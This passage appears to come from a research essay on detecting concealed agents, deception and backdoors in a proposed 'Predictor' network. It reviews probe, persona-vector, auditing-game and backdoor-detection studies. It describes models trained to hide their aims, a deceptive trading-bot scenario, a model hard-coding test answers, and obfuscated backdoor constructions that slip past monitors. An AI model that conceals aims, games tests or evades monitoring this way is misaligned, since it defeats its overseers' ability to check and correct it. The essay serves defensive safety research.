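They can then ask the Predictor directly how probable A is. If it returns 0.02, its answers contradict one another, and somebody should find out why. This calculation needs no access to activations, so a detector based on activations should at least do better than it does. (The calculation is useless when the answers under A and not A are the same, because the denominator is then zero.)

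### Whose belief and whose emotion

A model that describes people has to keep their beliefs separate from the facts. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, looked for this separation in Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small language model. In one story, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. If Noor doesn't see the swap, "the pitcher contains oat milk" is false but Noor believes it. The researchers trained linear probes on each attention head, some to predict whether such a statement was true in the story and others to predict whether the main character believed it.

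Many heads encoded whether the statement was true. Most predicted the character's belief no better than chance, but a group in the middle layers exceeded 80 percent accuracy. To test whether the model uses these representations, Zhu and colleagues steered it while it answered questions about the characters' beliefs.

| Steering of Mistral-7B | Accuracy when the character is mistaken | Accuracy when the character is right |
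|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 0.95 |
| Random direction | 0.33 | 0.97 |
| Towards "the character believes it" | 0.30 | 0.96 |
| Away from "it is true" | 0.49 | 0.84 |
| Towards "the character believes it and it is false" | 0.66 | 0.85 |

Steering along the direction for the character's belief alone made no real difference, even though a probe could read the belief. The researchers suggest that the model's representation of the facts outweighed it. Steering worked best along the direction that contrasted the character's belief with the facts. It also helped somewhat with predicting what the character would do next, raising accuracy for mistaken characters from 0.30 to 0.40.

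Zhu and colleagues call the facts of the story the model's own belief. This is an interpretation, because the labels came from the stories and not from anything the model held to be true. The result is still encouraging for a Predictor, because it suggests that the same network can represent "the clerk believes the audit is over" and "the audit is over" separately, and that a probe for one need not respond to the other.

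Anthropic's *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) studied emotions in a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model wrote 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions, and the researchers averaged its activations over the stories to get a direction for each emotion. The emotions belonged to characters in the stories, but the directions also affected the Assistant's preferences. The researchers measured these by asking the model to choose between many pairs of activities and converting its choices into Elo ratings, the kind used in chess. Steering with the "hostile" direction while the model read an activity lowered that activity's rating by 303 points on average, and steering with "blissful" raised it by 212. For comparison, being trusted with something important had a rating of 2,465, and helping to defraud elderly people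 had a rating of 583.

The researchers then used dialogues in which the two speakers felt different emotions. The direction for an emotion in the current speaker was nearly perpendicular to the direction for the same emotion in the other speaker. Whether the speaker was the human or the Assistant made almost no difference, and the pattern was the same when the characters were called Person 1 and Person 2. So the model distinguishes the current speaker from the other one, but it doesn't seem to have separate emotion directions for its own character.

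The directions also depend on what the model needs at each point in the text. When the word "her" referred back to a calm friend in a story, the representation of the friend's calm reappeared in the later layers. In another test, the "terrified" direction was more active when a user reported taking 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol, a dangerous dose, than when the dose was safe. The user was cheerful, so Sofroniew and colleagues interpret this as the model's assessment of the situation, which means a probe that detects "terrified" here isn't measuring anybody's emotion.

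They found no sign of an emotional state that stays active for a character throughout. They think such a state, if it exists, may be nonlinear or may lie in information that attention heads can fetch from earlier positions. Beckmann and Butlin calculate that when the language model Llama 3 70B processes the 101st token of a text, its attention heads have 64,000 separate connections to earlier positions. A probe on the activation at one position may therefore miss most of the information available to the network.

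*From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) found that language models with assistant training predict the next word with more certainty when reading their own text than when reading another model's. This was still true when every model wrote as a pirate, so the effect isn't only due to the Assistant's style. The Predictor doesn't read its own output, so it may have no similar signal for recognizing its own text. Its data include the source of each communication act, so it might distinguish the person who made a statement from the people mentioned in it. But these are all agents described in the data, not an actor behind the whole dataset or a process in the network's own weights.

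### Too many liars

A good Predictor represents many liars, so a deception detector will often respond when nothing is wrong with the Predictor. Suppose researchers scan a million queries. Somebody lies in 200,000 of them, and ten others get false answers because the Predictor relies on a strategic theory. A detector that responds to 90 percent of the liars and all ten false answers raises 180,010 alarms, of which about one in 18,000 comes from a false answer. A stricter threshold might remove those ten alarms before it removed the ones caused by liars, since a flagrant fraud in the records could easily produce a larger projection than a theory that affects one payment.

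The evidence suggests that directions computed from a model's own answers also respond to other people's words. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) computed directions for 385 personality traits from a model's first-person answers. It then had the model read quotations from fictional characters, such as Michael Corleone in *The Godfather*, and projected the model's activations onto those directions. For each of 256 characters, it compared the resulting profile with an existing personality profile, using the 195 best-defined traits. The median correlation was 0.403, and 93 percent of the correlations were positive, although the quotations contained almost no words that name traits.

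This is useful for learning what Corleone is like. But a Predictor's records are full of quotations, so a persona direction that worked on the Predictor would probably respond to Corleone too. That response would be a false alarm, even though the direction was measuring correctly.

Researchers could look only at questions where nobody has a motive to deceive, such as the melting point of lead. A strong deception signal there would be strange and worth investigating. But the questions where a false answer does the most harm often involve people, and a strategic theory needs to differ from an honest one on only a few of those questions.

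More varied training examples may not solve this either. Sofroniew and colleagues also trained a probe to recognise which of 15 emotions a character had, using dialogues in which the character showed the emotion, hid it or talked about something else. On new dialogues of the same kind, the probe was right 76 percent of the time when the character hid the emotion, compared with about 7 percent by chance. But when they ran it on ordinary documents, the passages with the strongest signal had little discernible emotional content. They suspect that the probe had learned peculiarities of its training dialogues. A "strategic actor" probe could do equally well on synthetic ledgers and then respond to features of real ones that have nothing to do with strategic actors.

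### The Explainer writes

The Explainer is a better candidate for the standard recipe, because it writes the statements whose truth values the Predictor then samples. Researchers could have the Explainer answer the same query many times, and use a judge to separate the sets of statements that mention an actor with a motive from those that don't. Subtracting one group's average activations from the other's would give a direction, and steering along it should change how often such actors appear. But this direction would only represent a subject that the statements are about. An Explainer used by a bank, for example, may often propose thieves simply because the bank has many thefts.

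For the Explainer, something closer to a persona would be a habit in what it proposes, such as leaving out whatever would be alarming. Suppose the question is whether a chemical plant will have an accident, and the Predictor gives a probability of 0.2 that somebody has falsified the sensor readings. The probability of an accident is 0.9 if somebody has and 0.05 otherwise:

P(accident) = 0.2 · 0.9 + 0.8 · 0.05 = 0.22

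If the Explainer never proposes that the readings are false, a perfect Predictor still outputs 0.22, because it accounts for unmentioned possibilities. An imperfect one might miss this possibility and output 0.05. So the Explainer can influence which possibilities an imperfect Predictor accounts for, but not whether a statement is true.

A judge could not detect this habit from a single set of statements, because leaving one possibility out of a short list is normal. The judge would have to compare many lists with what a good explainer would have proposed.

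A habit of this kind could persist within one explanation. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes how a text generator can take its own earlier output as evidence. For example, a language model that is uncertain who wrote a research paper may generate the name "Maxwell" and then continue as though Maxwell were the author. The Predictor's control over truth values protects the Explainer from the crudest version of this mistake. But if the Explainer writes its statements one after another, a reassuring beginning could still make a reassuring continuation more likely, much as a persona persists in a language model.

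### The case for transfer and the case against

Good prediction of people requires some representation of who is acting. Douglas and colleagues illustrate how much depends on this with a card game in which a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win, a heart on the first turn wins half the time, and any other sequence loses. Among random players, only a third of the winners begin with a diamond, although a diamond is the best opening for anyone who will go on to play well. To extend their example, suppose that one player in ten is an expert who always plays diamonds and the rest play at random. After two diamonds, the probability that the player is an expert is

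0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 · 0.25) ≈ 0.31

and the probability of a third diamond is about 0.65. A predictor that ignored who was playing would miss this. The same should hold for a predictor of emails and ledgers, so one can expect a good Predictor to distinguish the careful authors in its data from the careless or dishonest ones.

Researchers could also restore the missing text. Bengio and colleagues argue that next-word probabilities are recoverable from a good Predictor, so a program could query it for what a villain would probably write next, pick a word at random according to those probabilities, and continue. To avoid a separate query for every word in the vocabulary, the program could query whether the next word is in the first half of a numbered word list, choose a half at random according to the probability, and repeat within that half until one word remains. With about 130,000 words, this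 takes 17 queries per word, or 3,400 for a 200-word answer. An ordinary judge could then evaluate the text, and researchers could compute persona vectors from the activations that produced it.

Those vectors might not be as clean as a chatbot's, but results from language models give some grounds for optimism. Sofroniew and colleagues extracted effective directions from stories about other people, and Moskvoretskii and colleagues found usable persona vectors very early in pretraining, before the model wrote fluently.

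Even if most of this is correct, the argument against transfer is that the vectors would describe characters in the data. A Predictor that forecasts a villain's next word with perfect honesty would produce an excellent villain vector, but that vector would not show whether the Predictor's estimate of a risk is honest.

The vectors may also have less to capture. In a language model, a character's manner affects almost every word that follows, so tracking it helps the network predict those words. The Predictor returns one number, which for most questions depends only on whether the manager is lying about the transfers, not on whether he is charming. It also has no Assistant to serve as a baseline. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* reports that even within one language model, a trait's representation depends on the active persona, so a direction from the simulated villain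 may not match the one the Predictor uses to represent the possibility that a villain is involved.

Persona detection therefore seems likely to carry over for people described in the records, but unlikely to for the agents that would make a Predictor dangerous. A strategic theory has no typical writing style, and researchers have no labelled examples of such theories. They could detect an inner optimizer by its effect on unrelated answers, but a persona vector would help only if the optimizer happened to use the same direction.

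An experiment could settle part of this. Researchers could start with a pretrained model, which LawZero rules out for the Predictor itself but allows for comparison. They could compute persona vectors in that model, fine-tune it with LawZero's objective, and compute *v* from stated premises at several stages. They could then test whether the old "evil" vector still affects forecasts about villains, and whether it also affects questions without a villain.

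If the persona direction affected only the forecasts about villains, fine-tuning would have turned a character the model could play into one it only describes. If the direction also lowered the estimated risk of an unrelated chemical process, part of the old persona would still be influencing the answers. Either result would apply only to a Predictor fine-tuned from a language model. A direction might survive fine-tuning even if LawZero's objective would never have produced it, so researchers would also have to train a network of the same size from scratch on contextualized data.

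## What concealment would remove from the signature

An agent hypothesis in a world model, or an agent in the network's own weights, could escape detection by not revealing its plans, by misbehaving only where nobody checks, or by storing its plans in a form that auditors can't read. Each method would remove different evidence.

### Three grades of concealment

An agent with an *unstated aim* never says what it wants, but the aim still affects things that people check. For example, a finance manager who is stealing may never write that he is, but his transfers favour one account.

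With *matched predictions*, the theory's predictions match an honest theory's wherever anyone checks them but differ elsewhere, for example in the answer about one payment. A strategic theory has this grade of concealment by construction.

A *hidden encoding* contains information about the agent that a particular probe can't detect, though another probe might. Suppose two numbers in an activation are each 1 or −1, and there is a thief when they are equal. The activations with a thief are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and those without one are (1, −1) and (−1, 1). If all four are equally common, both groups average to (0, 0), so the difference between the averages is zero. No straight line separates the groups either. But the product of the two numbers is 1 with a thief and −1 without, so a probe that multiplies them would always be right.

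These grades can occur separately. A network might represent a strategic theory in a direction that a linear probe can read, even though all its checked answers match the honest theory. An honest network might also encode the weather in a way that no linear probe can read.

### The argument for a missing signature

There is a simple argument that a concealed agent would have no clean direction:

1. Researchers find persona directions through a visible contrast, such as kind answers against cruel ones.
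2. A concealed agent supplies no such contrast.
3. Without a contrast, a method built on contrast returns nothing informative.

The contrast doesn't have to be visible in anything the network writes. Lu and colleagues computed a role's vector only if their judge accepted at least ten answers as showing the role. But when they had Gemma 2, before its assistant training, read answers written by the finished chat model, the main directions were nearly identical in the two models. Nadaf's experiment kept even the words the same and changed only the description of the speaker, and the subspace from that contrast still mattered for broad misalignment. These methods need a difference that the researcher knows about and can put into the input. This is a weaker requirement than visible behaviour, but it still excludes an aim that nobody has thought of.

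Whether a concealed agent supplies a contrast depends on the grade. An agent with an unstated aim does supply one, through its effects. With matched predictions there is none in the audited records, where the log-odds never move, but there must be one elsewhere. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, give an example with a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. The outcome depends on blood pressure and on facts about the patient that nobody observes. The AI could be using either of two causal models, which imply these chances of a good outcome:

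| | Ordinary patients, either model | Second drug fixes blood pressure, model 1 | Second drug fixes blood pressure, model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment A | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Treatment B | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

The two models also match on how often each outcome occurs with each blood pressure, so no quantity of records about ordinary patients can distinguish them. Once a second drug fixes everyone's blood pressure, an AI with model 1 prefers treatment B and an AI with model 2 prefers treatment A. Bellot and colleagues prove exactly when an observer can rule out a choice in such a new situation, and here the observer can rule out neither treatment. Ruling one out is easier if the new situation was already common in the old data. Their proof is about observers who see only behaviour, so it doesn't limit researchers who can look inside the network. Even without looking inside, somebody who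 thought of the second drug could get different answers from the two AIs by asking about it, but the hard part is thinking of that drug.

A behavioural test can also miss a difference that a finer measurement detects. Nadaf fine-tuned models on insecure code, with or without a framing that made it educational. The judge rated 1.8 to 5.2 percent of answers as misaligned after the plain version and 4.5 to 8.0 percent after the educational one, the reverse of what earlier work would suggest. Nadaf also calculated how far the first training step would shift the model's probabilities towards misaligned answers to unrelated questions. The plain version shifted them further in 69 percent of 75 groups of questions, an effect of the code's intended use that the judge's ratings didn't reveal. The extra shift was only about 7 percent of the shift common to both versions, and neither model was concealing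 anything.

The premise that the method would return nothing is wrong in a way that could mislead people. Subtracting one average from another almost always produces a vector. Take activations with 5,000 independent numbers and two groups of 100 examples that don't differ at all. Chance alone gives a difference with a length of about

√(2 · 5,000 / 100) = 10

times the standard deviation of a single number. Researchers can catch this error by trying the vector on new examples, which it will fail to separate.

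A real but irrelevant difference, like the rudeness in evil answers, is harder to catch because it separates new examples too. If researchers compare ledgers from a bank they suspect with ledgers from one they trust, they may well get a direction for the banks' accounting software, which will also separate new ledgers from the same two banks. To limit this problem, *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of how models decline to answer, builds pairs from a shared template and changes only the part that should make the model decline.

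The argument is sound for researchers who collect only records on which the two theories agree. But it doesn't show that the network lacks a direction for the agent, because researchers can also get a contrast from stated premises, hypothetical questions or a description of the speaker.

### Who does the hiding

A thief who hides his transfers is harder to infer from the data, but he doesn't control how a neural network represents him. Training determines that, and it favors keeping track of secretive people because they affect what happens next. If the network does infer that he exists, his secrecy doesn't make that inference harder to read from the network.

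A network can represent a strategic theory in which an actor wants to evade probes without encoding the theory in a way that evades them. The actor could influence the encoding from inside the model only if the network's simulation of it had become an inner optimizer. If the theory is true, the actor could also influence the encoding from outside, by selecting the network's training data.

An inner optimizer is in a better position because the weights implement it. Its outputs affect the network's error, which determines how training changes the weights. To use this influence to evade a probe, it would need an accurate model of both the probe and the training process, which is a strong assumption. Bengio and colleagues expect training to penalise an inner optimizer that gives false answers, but they concede that the network could hold non-verbal beliefs that never appear in the Explainer's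 statements.

Developers could cause the problem themselves, because training a network against a monitor can favour whatever the monitor fails to detect. A probe can also miss an encoding that nobody tried to hide, as happens when a network represents a quantity along a curve, so an encoding that is hard to detect is not a sign of bad intent.

### The computation that decides when to deviate

A system that is honest only where people check must somehow distinguish those cases from the rest, which an honest system doesn't need to do. This extra computation might leave a trace even if the two systems give the same answers wherever people check.

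This objection is fairly strong for an inner optimizer, which has to decide when to act, but weaker for a strategic theory. If the theory includes the claim that a certain payment is safe, the network can derive the false answer with the same machinery it uses to derive the consequences of any other theory, without having to detect whether anyone is watching.

Even where the trace exists, it may appear only on rare inputs. If the system deviates on one query in a million, a random sample of 10,000 queries has about a 1 percent chance of including such a query, and researchers would need about 3 million queries for a 95 percent chance. On every query, the system must run some of the computation that decides whether to deviate, but that computation can be hard to recognise.

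Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, give an example that Thomas Read found. In terms of the bank, suppose a program approves a payment if boxes 20 and 21 on a form are both ticked. Somebody alters it so that it also approves the payment when boxes 1 to 20 are ticked and box 21 is empty. Computer scientists call such an alteration a backdoor, and the input that activates it a trigger. If each box has an even chance of being ticked, the two programs disagree on about one form in 2 million.

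The obvious way to write the altered program includes a step that checks whether boxes 1 to 20 all have ticks. This step gives a "yes" on one form in about a million, so a monitor that looks for rare internal events would notice it. But there is another way. Let *x* be 1 for a tick and 0 for an empty box, start with r = x₁, and for each box *k* from 2 to 20 compute

r ← (r or (x₂₁ and xₖ)) and xₖ

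If box 21 has a tick, *r* copies the current box, so it is 1 half the time. If box 21 is empty, *r* stays at 1 only as long as every box so far has had a tick. The last value of *r* is the program's decision. Every operation in this version receives every possible combination of its inputs on at least one in eight forms, so none of them does anything unusual on the trigger.

A monitor that checked *r* and box 21 together would still detect the backdoor, because late in the process *r* is almost never 1 when box 21 is empty. But it would have to combine the right two values, and a layer with 5,000 numbers has about 12.5 million pairs. Christiano and colleagues suggest first rewriting the formula so that the rare event shows up in a single place, but they don't have a general method for doing this.

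### When a defender can detect a changed function

In some cases, inspecting a finished model cannot feasibly reveal a hidden backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company could install a backdoor that approves anyone who makes specific changes to a few digits of the application. For some kinds of model, and under standard cryptographic assumptions, the paper proves that no efficient test can distinguish the altered model from an honestly trained one, even with full access to the weights and the training data. Applications that trigger the backdoor must be extremely rare in ordinary data, or the bank could notice the errors.

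But the bank may not need to know whether the model has a backdoor. It may be enough to know whether the application on the desk is setting one off. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, a post by the Alignment Research Center, where Christiano and colleagues did this work, stresses the difference between these two tasks. The paper studies detection on a given input as a game over some class of functions that answer yes or no:

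1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function *f* from the class.
2. Chance picks a trigger from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses an altered function *f\** from the same class. It must disagree with *f* on the trigger, and may disagree with *f* on at most a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either *f* with a random input or *f\** with the trigger, each with probability one half. The defender can read the function's full description and must work out which pair it is.

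For a Predictor, the function could be whether its estimate of some harm exceeds 5 percent.

The defender can succeed only because the trigger is random. If the attacker could choose it, he could take two functions that agree almost everywhere and call either one the original, and no defender would do better than guessing.

With unlimited computing power, whether the defender can win depends on the class's VC dimension, the largest number of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of yes and no. For neural networks, this is similar to the number of parameters, according to ARC. Christiano and colleagues prove that the defender can win almost every time if and only if ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension. Their defender learns a new function from a sample of the suspect function's answers, then uses it to predict the answer for the input in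 question. It repeats this with new samples and raises the alarm if most of the new functions disagree with the suspect one on that input.

Each sample has to be small enough that it probably contains no altered answers. With a VC dimension of 1,000 and ε at one in a million, the proof uses samples of about 200,000 answers, and the defender wins at least

1 − 3 · 1,000 / 200,000 = 98.5 percent

of the time if it repeats the procedure often enough. With a VC dimension of a billion, ε would have to be far below one in a billion. ARC considers an ε that small reasonable for an AI that only pretends to cooperate, since training would tend to remove a more frequent disagreement.

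ARC nevertheless doubts that this defence would work against such an AI, because the AI's trigger wouldn't be random and learning a new model could reproduce whatever went wrong the first time. This problem seems even more serious for a strategic theory. If the prior favours that theory, fresh networks with the same prior would probably extend the sampled answers in the same false way, and the vote would confirm their false answers.

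A defender that has to finish in a reasonable time can still defend any class that a computer can learn efficiently. Decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, have a much faster defence if the inputs are uniformly random. A tree altered to change the answer on only a few inputs usually has many questions on the path to the changed answer, so the defender counts the questions. In an honest tree with 1,000 possible endpoints, fewer than one random input in a million goes through 30 or more questions.

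For Boolean circuits, which are made of simple logic gates and are about as expressive as neural networks, the defender loses. This proof also relies on cryptographic assumptions. The attacker starts with a function whose answers look random to anyone without a secret key. He removes the part of the key that covers the trigger, writes the wrong answer for that one input into the circuit, and scrambles the circuit to hide how it works. Without the full key, no efficient defender can calculate the right answer for that input, so it can't tell that the written one is wrong.

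Ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything so precise, as Christiano and colleagues acknowledge. They find it much more plausible that a trained network would be obscure in some looser sense. They also point out that a defender with the original key would win easily, and that developers have something comparable because they can observe the whole training process. LawZero would have the dataset and could keep every saved version of the Predictor, but nobody has proved that this is enough.

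Cryptographic protection also depends on how the trigger's rule gets into the network. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers an attacker who can influence training only through the labels on poisoned examples. Such an attacker can't get this protection, because the attacker's training procedure learned the rule from labelled examples, and a defender with equally many can run the same procedure and learn it too.

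Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In one test, the trigger was any list of 16 numbers with a value of at least 512 at a secret position. The attacker's models followed this rule with an accuracy of 0.86 to 0.94, and the defender's models reconstructed it with an accuracy of 0.85 to 0.93. A rule that combined all 16 numbers with secret weights was too complicated for the attacker to install or the defender to reconstruct. Both sides performed at chance, although the attacker's models had memorised most of their training examples.

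The defender still has to get examples of the trigger. Kaneko tried an existing method that searches the altered model for likely triggers. When the trigger required up to eight phrases to appear together, the search found good enough examples, though larger sets of phrases required more examples. With ten phrases, most attempts failed. Kaneko also considers a linear probe on fixed activations a poor choice of defender and doesn't take its limits to apply to all defenders. A network as large as the attacker's may easily learn a rule that a linear probe can't.

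Kaneko's proof does not cover a strategic theory, because the false answer comes from the prior and not from any example in the dataset. A defender who reran the training would get the same false answer and have no label to compare it with.

### What a null result means

Suppose researchers search a Predictor for a concealed agent and find nothing. By Bayes' rule,

odds after the search = odds before · P(no alarm | agent) / P(no alarm | no agent)

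Suppose the probability of an agent was 10 percent before the search, and the detector raises a false alarm 5 percent of the time when there is no agent. How much a null result changes that probability then depends on what fraction of real agents the detector would catch.

| Share of agents that the detector catches | Probability of an agent after a null result |
|---|---|
| 90 percent | 1.2 percent |
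| 30 percent | 7.6 percent |
| 5 percent | 10 percent |

In the last row, the detector is as likely to raise an alarm without an agent as with one, and its silence means nothing.

Researchers can estimate the share by planting what they are looking for and checking whether their method finds it. Nadaf did this for a different question, whether the model's error is unusually flat along the persona directions. The exponent is 2 for an ordinary curve and higher for an unusually flat one, and it was 2.00 for the persona directions. The method returned 4.00 for a curve that Nadaf had deliberately made flat, which shows that it can detect flatness, so the 2.00 is evidence against flatness along the persona directions.

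Researchers can train systems to have various unstated aims and count how many of these planted agents the detector finds. A null result then makes agents like the planted ones less likely. How much less likely it makes other kinds of agent depends on how closely they resemble the planted ones, and there is no formula for that.

For matched predictions, a null result on the checked records is almost no evidence against a concealed agent, because the agent would give the same answers there as an honest theory and might leave no trace in the activations. Running the detector on the query that somebody is about to act on is better, since a deviation that matters would have to occur there. If the detector catches planted deviations on similar queries, finding none on this query is some evidence that this answer is honest, but not that the next one is. Researchers could also state the strategic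 theory as a premise and look for a direction in the activations that represents it. If they find none, the network may not represent the theory, or the wording may have missed it.

If an encoding is hidden, researchers can safely conclude only that this probe found nothing at this layer. The probe is in the last row of the table by definition. More flexible probes would catch some hidden encodings, such as the one with two equal numbers, and researchers can plant those encodings to check. But they can plant only the encodings they can think of, and the proof about circuits describes one that no efficient detector would find.

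## What language models with hidden aims have shown

Researchers have planted hidden aims in language models and counted how often searchers found them. In some of these experiments, the searchers didn't know what they were looking for, and anyone inspecting a Predictor would be in the same position.

### Probes for a hidden trigger

One of the earliest and most encouraging results came in April 2024, when Anthropic reported on probes for "sleeper agents". These are language models that its researchers had trained to behave normally until the input contained a trigger, and then to write code with security holes or insult the user.

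The contrast set paired a question about whether the model was doing something dangerous with the answers "yes" and "no", and included neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. Linear detectors made from such pairs had an AUROC above 99 percent. The AUROC is the probability that a random input that sets off the harmful behaviour scores higher than a random one that doesn't, so guessing gives 50 percent. The method worked well across several base models, triggers and training methods, and for both kinds of harmful behaviour. Anthropic's explanation is that these models have a very prominent linear representation of whether an input will set off the harmful behaviour.

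The hidden behaviour had a direction, and the researchers could find it without using what they knew about the behaviour. But they knew that each model had a trigger, and they needed examples of it to measure the AUROC. If the trigger is rare, even a detector with a high AUROC can raise far more false alarms than correct ones.

### Whether the examples contain deception

A sleeper agent may not be deceiving anyone, because its behavior may be a trained reflex rather than a strategy. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) raise this question in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* and compare sleeper agents with animals. An opossum plays dead by instinct, which fools predators. A dog may whine at the door because whining has led to play in the garden, without any idea of what its owner believes. A poker player, by contrast, bluffs to influence what the opponent thinks. Smith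 and colleagues want detectors for the poker player's kind of deception, since a system that reasons about its overseers' beliefs might also work around their tests.

Changing what the target seems to believe can help distinguish these cases. If the dog keeps whining at an obviously sceptical owner, it probably isn't reasoning about the owner. For a trained model the answer is often unclear. In one experiment that Smith and colleagues discuss, a model was rewarded for favouring loan applicants of certain nationalities and penalised by a monitor for mentioning nationality in its summaries. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically. It might have been planning to hide its bias, or just have acquired a habit of writing critically about people from some countries.

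The examples used to test deception probes have a similar problem. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues studied linear probes for strategic deception, and in one of their test scenarios a language model plays a trading bot. The bot gets a tip that company policy forbids it to use. If it trades on the tip anyway, its manager asks whether it had inside information, so the researchers know in advance what the model has to hide. But Smith and colleagues point out that the model may be writing the part of a dishonest trader for a reader who knows the scene is invented. If so, a probe that works on this scenario may be detecting a dishonest persona rather than deception by the model itself.

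Some evidence suggests that models recognise such scenes as fiction. In another test, the model plays a guard who has to hide a possible security breach from the President. In its reply, Gemini 2.5 Pro described its own posture and steady voice, as in a novel. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who would most likely write prompts like those in this test, it very often answered an AI safety researcher.

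A prompt can also change what a model treats as true. When a prompt stated that Gemini was Qwen, a model from another company, getting Gemini to abandon that identity was very difficult. "I am Qwen" contradicts what Gemini writes elsewhere, but labelling it a lie would probably be a mistake.

Smith and colleagues consider the easier target of detecting when a model states something it believes to be false, whether or not it means to mislead anyone. Researchers would still have to establish what the model believes. This target suits a Predictor better, because a Predictor has no character to play. If an inner optimizer lowered a risk estimate, the network might contain both the better estimate and the false answer, and a probe could look for the difference. With a strategic theory, there may be no difference to find, because the false answer is the network's best estimate.

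### Searching without knowing the aim

In an auditing game, one group of researchers gives a model a hidden aim and others try to identify it. Marks and colleagues ran one in 2025 with a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5. The model's hidden aim concerned reward models, the networks that score a chatbot's answers during reinforcement learning.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes how the model acquired this aim. The first stage of training included documents about an invented University of Oxford paper. According to the invented paper, all reward models share 52 preferences, such as liking recipes that include chocolate and disliking advice to see a doctor. The second stage taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal that it was doing so.

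Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, report that three of the four teams in the original game found the aim. They did so mainly through the training data. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), when interpretability tools helped auditors in earlier rounds, they led them from the odd behaviour back to the documents that had caused it. In a later round, AI agents replaced the human teams, which made the game repeatable. The agents could succeed with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one whose training text left out the invented paper. The autoencoder may therefore have worked mainly as a way to search the data.

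Sheshadri and colleagues extended the game with AI auditors to 56 models built from the open model Llama 3.3 70B. Each model plays a fictitious assistant called PRISM-4 and has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a slight preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, training some models on 3,000 example conversations mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 invented documents about tests in which PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour. Many of the models readily disclosed the behaviour when asked, so the researchers also trained them not to, again in two ways. The more effective way was to penalise the model's earlier disclosures as well as reward answers that disclosed nothing.

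The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in most runs it also had one extra tool. At the end of each run it submitted ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any matched the planted behaviour. Each combination of model and tool got 16 runs.

| Extra tool | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| A second model writes many texts for the audited model to continue | 58.0 percent |
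| The audited model writes many messages as the user | 53.2 percent |
| A second model chooses many forced openings for the answers | 51.6 percent |
| None | 35.5 percent |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3 percent |

The three best tools use only the model's output. When the agent had to choose the inputs for these tools itself, it succeeded between 34.5 and 35.0 percent of the time, so the improvement came from trying many varied inputs.

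The tool most like a persona vector did worst. Sheshadri and colleagues computed an honesty direction from honest and dishonest answers and added it to the model's activations. The steered models often confessed to misbehaviour they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on these false leads.

Four other tools also used activations. On models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against disclosure, the five tools together raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

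These averages cover results that varied widely between behaviours. One model expressed scepticism about AI regulation, but only when a conversation turned to specific laws. The agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs without an extra tool, and in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, which showed features about regulation and criticism of government. It succeeded in 14 runs with an activation oracle, a language model that answers questions about another model's activations, and in 15 with many forced openings.

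Another model gave only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic, and none of the activation-based tools helped the agent discover this. When the model wrote messages as the user, the user claimed to work at Anthropic, which led the agent to test how the model treated people from different companies. The agent identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how the researchers had planted it.

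The agent could also have the right evidence but fail to understand it. For example, one model hard-coded the expected test answers into its programs instead of solving the problem. The sparse autoencoder picked out features for the format of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about code.

The agent didn't know the behaviours, but the people who built its tools had tuned those tools on 12 models with six behaviours they knew. A program also needs the correct answer to score the ten guesses, and somebody auditing a Predictor wouldn't have it.

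### Turning activations into text

A direction only measures a property that somebody thought of contrasting, or that happens to stand out in an analysis. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed a tool that describes an activation in ordinary language, without a question or a contrast set. It consists of two networks that start as copies of the audited model. The verbalizer receives an activation *h* and writes a description. The reconstructor receives only the description and produces an estimate *ĥ* of the original activation. Training adjusts both networks to reduce the average of

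‖h − ĥ‖²

The researchers compare this error with the error from always guessing the average activation. If the tool's error is 30 percent as large, the tool has explained 70 percent of the variation. Their finished tools explained between 60 and 80 percent.

This training doesn't reward descriptions for being true. The two networks could have developed a private code, in which odd phrases carried information that a human reader wouldn't notice. To check, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions or translated them into French before giving them to the reconstructor. The explained variation fell only a little, so the networks seem to rely mostly on the ordinary meaning of the words.

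The descriptions still contain many false statements. One description, for a passage about Korean history, mentioned a historical source that the passage didn't. General themes were right more often than details, and a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at several positions in the text. Claims about the model's reasoning are harder to check than claims about the input, which anyone can check by rereading it.

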